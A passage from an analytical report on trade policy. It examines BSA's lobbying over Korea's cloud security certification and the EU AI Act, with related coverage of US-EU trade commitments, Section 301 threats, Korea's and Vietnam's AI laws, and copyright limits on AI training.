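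The pledge leaves Korea room to keep CSAP. CSAP complies if discrimination means only rules that explicitly treat foreign companies differently, but probably does not if it also includes rules that foreign companies find much harder to meet. Korea took the narrower view in the dispute over network fees. A presidential official told The Korea Times (2026) in April that claims of discrimination were contrary to the facts because Korea had passed no law to enforce such fees.

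In March 2026, Korea did give way on another complaint in USTR's report by conditionally approving Google's request to export detailed map data, 19 years after the company first asked. The government cited tourism, but analysts told Asia Economy that the decision was mainly a bargaining chip in the tariff talks. BSA had asked for "explicit and enforceable commitments" on CSAP, and the pledge, as USTR described it, contains nothing close to that.

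### The move to the National Intelligence Service

Early in 2026 the Korean press reported that the government planned to make the NIS the only authority approving cloud services for public bodies. CSAP would become a voluntary certificate for the private sector. BSA warned USTR on 25 February that this could make matters worse, and raised the same concerns with Korea's trade ministry the next day (BSA, 2026).

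BSA expected the NIS to carry most or all of CSAP's requirements into its own framework, and to apply them with less transparency and less regard for trade obligations. It also feared that a voluntary certificate would become compulsory in practice. As a precedent, it cited electronic medical records, where Korea's health ministry adopted requirements similar to CSAP's and linked them to reimbursement and other incentives. The three certified American providers might also have to qualify again under new rules, after spending heavily to meet the old ones.

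In its 2026 report, USTR raised a similar concern about a framework that the NIS had announced in September 2025. The framework sorts public data into three levels of sensitivity, and American cloud companies feared that it would require physical separation for most of these levels. BSA and USTR were both relaying industry's expectations before the effects of the new system were known.

The government went ahead, and by 29 April it had announced that it would abolish CSAP for public-sector use and move to a single framework under the NIS, according to the law firm Yulchon's *Unification of Public Cloud Security Policy in Korea* (2026). Providers previously needed both a CSAP certificate and a separate NIS security review, and Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes the reform as ending that overlap. Whether the reform opens the market depends on which of the four requirements the NIS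 keeps. The agency's record is mixed, since its concerns led to the physical separation requirement but it also offered to relax the encryption rule.

### How much of this was BSA's doing

Other groups besides BSA also objected to the program. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Public Consultation on Amendments to Korea’s Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP)* (2023) to Korea's science minister in February 2023, soon after the tiers appeared. CCIA (2025) named restrictions on cloud services among the main barriers in its own NTE filing. *South Korea’s Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, criticized the program and cited the Chamber and CCIA in its first note. The House Judiciary Committee's July 2026 staff report on Korea then cited ITIF and CCIA in a footnote.

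Without naming BSA, Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, said the NTE report covers matters important to the US government "but also grievances raised by some companies", according to SemiWiki's *Washington also targets Korea’s Online Platform Act and other non-tariff barriers* (2026).

Korea's reforms are also hard to credit to BSA in particular, because Korea began its 2022 review in the same month that the US government raised the issue, and several groups were lobbying. BSA attributes the NIS's 2024 offer on encryption to "substantial advocacy efforts" but doesn't say whose. It also told USTR that Korean authorities had not been responsive in repeated meetings in Seoul.

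In 2022 BSA objected to CSAP and to a rule that financial companies using public clouds must keep certain data on servers in Korea. USTR listed both in its 2023 report. When it cut back the report in 2024, it kept CSAP, under government procurement, and dropped the financial rule. BSA's support was evidently not enough to keep a complaint in the report. CSAP may have survived because Korea's binding commitments on government procurement gave USTR a reason to pursue it even while retreating from digital trade rules.

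## The EU AI Act and other foreign AI laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most other uses lightly regulated. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate duties. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act applies to American companies that want to operate in the EU market. Several American trade groups treat the Act as a trade barrier, but BSA has been more restrained.

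### The Act in BSA's filings

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The EU chapter that BSA (2021) sent USTR six months later covered data transfers, French cloud policy and rules for banks' technology suppliers, but had no entry on the proposal. On AI, BSA asked only that the two sides seek "joint outcomes" through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which they had set up that year.

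BSA gave the Act its own entry in October 2022, when the EU was still negotiating the text. The entry listed some of the uses the Commission considered high-risk, including credit scoring, job recruitment, biometric identification and law enforcement. Suppliers of these systems would have to meet requirements on data governance, human oversight, transparency, recordkeeping and security. Before selling a system in the EU, they would also have to put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against those requirements.

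BSA did not say what the assessment would cost or ask the EU to drop it. For most of the listed uses, the Act as adopted lets suppliers carry out the assessment themselves, which limits European testing bodies' opportunity to delay American products.

BSA reported that a compromise text of July 2022 had narrowed the definition of AI and the high-risk category. The text still covered general-purpose AI whatever its level of risk. BSA evidently saw this as a drawback, but made no separate request about it. It supported the Act's risk-based approach and made four recommendations:

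- clarify the scope and definitions;
- base duties on processes and outcomes, and fit them to AI sold as a service;
- divide responsibility between providers and users in a way that reflects how companies supply AI;
- design enforcement that holds companies accountable without unduly burdening innovation.

A German software company could have made the same requests. BSA identified no American product that the Act would exclude and estimated no lost sales. Elsewhere in the chapter, it warned more bluntly that some EU measures on privacy, cybersecurity, data governance and cloud resilience "may constitute de facto market access barriers", but it did not list AI among them. BSA also raised a draft cloud certification scheme that might require providers to be immune from non-EU law, a condition American companies would struggle to meet.

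BSA did not complain that the Act would force companies to disclose proprietary information, although it objected to source code review in China and Korea in the same filing. The adopted Act lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system if they make a reasoned request, need the code to judge whether the system complies, and have found testing and documents insufficient. This is close to the case-by-case access that the USMCA allows, and BSA supports the USMCA's digital chapter.

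The 2022 entry concerned a draft, so it is poor evidence of what BSA later told USTR about the adopted law. BSA's later positions are easier to follow in its submissions to the EU.

### What BSA tells Brussels

General-purpose AI became a much bigger issue after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A year later, BSA (2023) and other technology associations wrote to the EU's negotiators that the proposals for regulating general-purpose models had "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions". The adopted Act requires developers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models have further duties, including risk assessment.

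BSA's members probably have different interests here. Those that develop large models must carry out the duties, while those that build products on other companies' models receive the documentation. Both groups can support a request for clearer definitions.

In January 2025, BSA (2025) and seven other industry groups warned more sharply that the EU's approach to AI regulation "risks sidelining Europe in the global race". EU officials are likely to receive this appeal to Europe's own economic interest better than a complaint about American exports.

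That November, the Commission moved some way toward its critics by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU digital laws. The AI part would postpone the main high-risk duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The EU's institutions agreed on the AI amendments in May 2026. On 25 May, BSA (2026) joined a coalition that urged member states not to weaken the "ambition" of the Digital Omnibus in Council negotiations. Since the AI part was agreed that month, the coalition was probably more concerned with the rest of the package, which covers data, privacy and cybersecurity.

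BSA's most specific complaint about the Act concerns how the Commission interprets it. In its July 2026 response to draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, BSA (2026) warned that several provisions could extend the category beyond what the Act provides, and made three requests.

BSA wanted the Commission to confirm that only genuinely high-risk uses trigger the strictest duties. The Act already exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, so how many systems face those duties depends largely on how broadly the Commission interprets the exemption in its guidelines. For example, a tool that sorts job applications by date should be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants should still count as high-risk.

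BSA also argued that an AI component should not become high-risk just because a company builds it into a larger system. This matters a good deal to enterprise software companies, whose customers may combine components in ways the seller doesn't foresee. If a translation tool became high-risk whenever an employer connected it to recruitment software, its supplier might have to meet all the high-risk requirements even though most uses of the tool are harmless. But a component can affect the larger system's results. A bad translation of a CV could lose an applicant the job, so someone has to be responsible for checking the translation.

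BSA's third request was that a system count as a "safety component" only if it directly affects the health and safety of people or property. This seems narrower than the law. The Act as adopted in 2024 also covered components that perform a safety function and those whose failure would endanger people or property. It did not limit the definition to direct effects, although a recital uses similar language for critical infrastructure. BSA may be right that a narrower rule would be more practical, but it would change the Act's scope.

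BSA gave Washington and Brussels the same substantive message, as far as the 2022 filing allows a comparison. In 2022 it endorsed a risk-based law with a clear and limited high-risk category, and in July 2026 it defended the same framework against what it saw as an overbroad interpretation. The Commission can rewrite a guideline, whereas USTR can only press the EU to do so. BSA did not call the Act protectionist, but by putting drafting advice into a filing on "significant trade barriers", it gave American negotiators a reason to treat disagreements over definitions as a trade matter.

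### The Act in the 2025 report and the US-EU deal

USTR covered the Act in its 2025 NTE report. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, welcomed the report for addressing "burdensome, anti-American measures" and named the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on the largest online platforms, as the most notable. NetChoice had criticized the 2024 edition for leaving foreign regulations unchallenged.

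BSA again emphasized agreements on data transfers, and the remark quoted in its *Aaron Cooper Comments on USTR National Trade Estimate Report* (2025) did not mention the AI Act. Other groups kept AI rules on USTR's agenda. CCIA, for example, made "potential challenges to the development of AI" a category in its October 2025 filing. The House also held a hearing on the Act in May 2025, where Heather testified for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, 2025).

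Industry also tried to get foreign AI rules addressed in the tariff talks. In NFTC's *Multi Association Letter on Addressing EU Digital Concerns in Trade Deals* (2025), associations including CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber, but not BSA, raised upcoming EU rules on cybersecurity, competition, cloud, AI and public procurement. They asked for "robust commitments" from the EU to avoid new discriminatory laws. Their model was Canada, which had just dropped its digital services tax as a condition of continued talks with Washington.

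The United States and the EU reached a framework deal that summer. According to *US EU Trade Framework Outcome and Next Steps* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, the deal averted a 30 percent American tariff on EU goods and European countermeasures on up to €93 billion of American exports. A Joint Statement on 21 August set out the details. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions. The EU also confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make online services pay telecommunications companies for carrying their traffic. The Joint Statement did not mention the AI Act.

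The EU and the United States can therefore dispute whether the Act is an "unjustified" barrier, and Covington notes that the lack of a binding legal text leaves room for conflicting readings. The two sides already disagreed about platform rules. EU officials had wanted to keep digital rules out of the negotiations, while the Americans wanted them covered as non-tariff barriers, and the dispute helped delay the Joint Statement, according to a Financial Times account cited by Brussels Signal (2025). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content, had been "kept out of the trade talks". He was not referring to the AI Act, but the published text gives the United States no clearer grounds for objecting to it than to those two laws.

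American groups read the commitment more broadly. CCIA's *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025) counted 67 digital barriers that the EU and its member states had enacted or proposed in recent years. CCIA complained that a significant number had been enacted since the August statement. It also reported that the United States exported $200 billion in digitally enabled services to the euro area in 2024, with a surplus of $107.6 billion. Those figures show how much trade is at stake. They also count somewhat against the claim that European rules shut American companies out, although exports might have been higher without the rules.

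In March 2026, BSA and the Global Data Alliance sent a letter, *Recommendations for Implementation of Digital Trade Commitments*, urging the United States, the EU and the member states to draw up and carry out a plan for several of the technology commitments in the deal's Joint Statement. The letter relied on promises both sides had already made, a milder approach than asking Washington to extract new ones. Since the Joint Statement contains no promise to amend the AI Act, the letter gives little support to the idea that BSA used the deal to attack the Act.

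A month later, American civil society groups asked the EU to resist. EPIC's *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations* (2026) argued that simplifying EU digital laws had failed to appease the Trump administration and had become "a new weapon for critics of EU digital efforts". The sequence of events fits that view, but European companies had also lobbied for simpler rules, so American pressure alone doesn't explain the Omnibus.

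The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope welcomed the deal's implementation in their *Joint Statement* (22 July 2026), but still wanted it to serve as a platform for addressing "outstanding barriers".

### Section 301 threats

The Trump administration has threatened retaliation mainly over platform rules and digital services taxes. These taxes, which France, Italy and some other member states levy on the revenue of large online companies, have the longest history under Section 301. USTR investigated several of them during Trump's first term, and in February 2025 Trump told the agency to consider reviving those cases.

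On 25 August 2025, soon after the Joint Statement, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules on digital services and markets. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September over its advertising business, Trump threatened a Section 301 case. The Commission had imposed that fine under ordinary competition law, which predates the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act by decades.

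In December 2025, USTR warned that it might impose fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what USTR called discriminatory treatment of American ones through lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. It named SAP, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral among the possible targets. SAP and Siemens Industry Software were both on BSA's 2022 membership list. BSA has a reason to prefer negotiation, since retaliation on behalf of American software companies could hit its own members.

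None of these threats singled out the AI Act. ITIF's 2026 NTE comment still called for a Section 301 investigation of EU practices, which suggests that USTR had not opened a general one into EU digital rules. An American company that objects to the Act's high-risk rules can point to an NTE entry and a broadly worded promise about digital barriers, but neither comes close to imposing a tariff.

### Whether the Act is a trade barrier

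The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research organization skeptical of much competition regulation, asked USTR to designate a range of EU digital measures as significant barriers in the 2026 report. Its legal argument is strongest on the draft cloud certification scheme. ICLE contends that requiring a local presence would effectively set a quota of zero for foreign suppliers, contrary to the EU's WTO commitments on market access and equal treatment in services. That argument does not apply to the AI Act, which sets no quota and lets a California company sell a compliant system in Europe.

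The case against the Act has to rest on cost. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The Commission had an interest in a low figure, and its estimate was for a draft of the law. Even a much higher figure would not measure lost American exports, because European suppliers pay too and companies can pass some of the cost on to customers.

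A compliance cost that is the same for every company can still burden exporters more. An American company with a handful of European customers must spread it over those few sales, while a European competitor spreads it over most of its business. This puts small exporters at a disadvantage, but the argument is much weaker for the large companies in BSA's membership, which sell across Europe and can bear a fixed cost more easily than most of their European rivals.

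In response to American criticism of its digital laws, the EU has said that they apply equally to all companies operating in its territory and that it has a sovereign right to regulate its own market. The first claim is largely correct for the AI Act. One exception is that suppliers of high-risk systems or general-purpose models must normally appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. Regulators need someone they can reach, and the cost is small, but European companies don't have to pay it. The extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models also fall mostly on American developers, because they make most of those models. The Act defines that category by capability, so an equally capable French model would also be covered.

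BSA judges foreign laws by whether they impose an unnecessary burden, and equal treatment does not settle that question. The EU has accepted a version of this test. WTO rules forbid technical regulations for products that restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires, and the EU notified the draft Act to the WTO in November 2021. The EU is therefore right that it writes its own laws, but its sovereignty argument is incomplete because WTO rules limit those laws. To show a breach, critics would have to identify a less restrictive rule that protected people equally well, not just complain that the Act is expensive. BSA's request on components comes closest because it proposes a narrower rule for a particular problem.

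### Other AI laws and copyright

BSA has made similar requests directly to governments in Asia. Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and regulates "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk one. In October 2025, BSA (2025) asked Korea to suspend the obligations on businesses while the government settled basic questions such as the definition of high-impact AI. That December, BSA (2025) repeated the request and asked the science ministry to withdraw changes that made the transparency duties more complex. It also asked the ministry to exempt minor modifications to an AI system from those duties. The request for a suspension goes further than anything in BSA's 2022 entry on the EU Act.

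Vietnam's draft AI law raised a more conventional trade issue for BSA because it included data localization. BSA (2025) asked the government to remove that provision, focus duties on high-risk systems and distinguish between companies that develop AI and those that deploy it. BSA sent these comments ten days before the NTE deadline. Its 2021 and 2022 filings predate both Korea's Act, passed in December 2024, and Vietnam's law, passed a year later.

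The one AI issue BSA pressed in both filings was copyright limits on AI training, and in 2021 it cited Brazil as an example. BSA had suggested that Brazil amend its copyright law to clarify that companies may reproduce content for "information analysis or research", but the government had not released the draft it promised. In January 2026, BSA was still seeking USTR's help with AI, and used its Special 301 submission to ask for greater legal certainty for AI innovation abroad (BSA 2026).

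BSA was more certain than the case law justified when it said that American law treats copying for AI training as fair use. In 2025, American judges accepted the defense in some training cases but rejected it in one where a company had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing product.

The EU AI Act also affects this dispute. The EU's copyright exception for commercial text and data mining lets copyright owners opt out. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs, and according to its recitals, this applies wherever the training took place. A company that trains a model lawfully in California may therefore have to respect EU opt-outs to sell it in Paris. This conflicts more directly with American law than any issue BSA raised about the Act in 2022.
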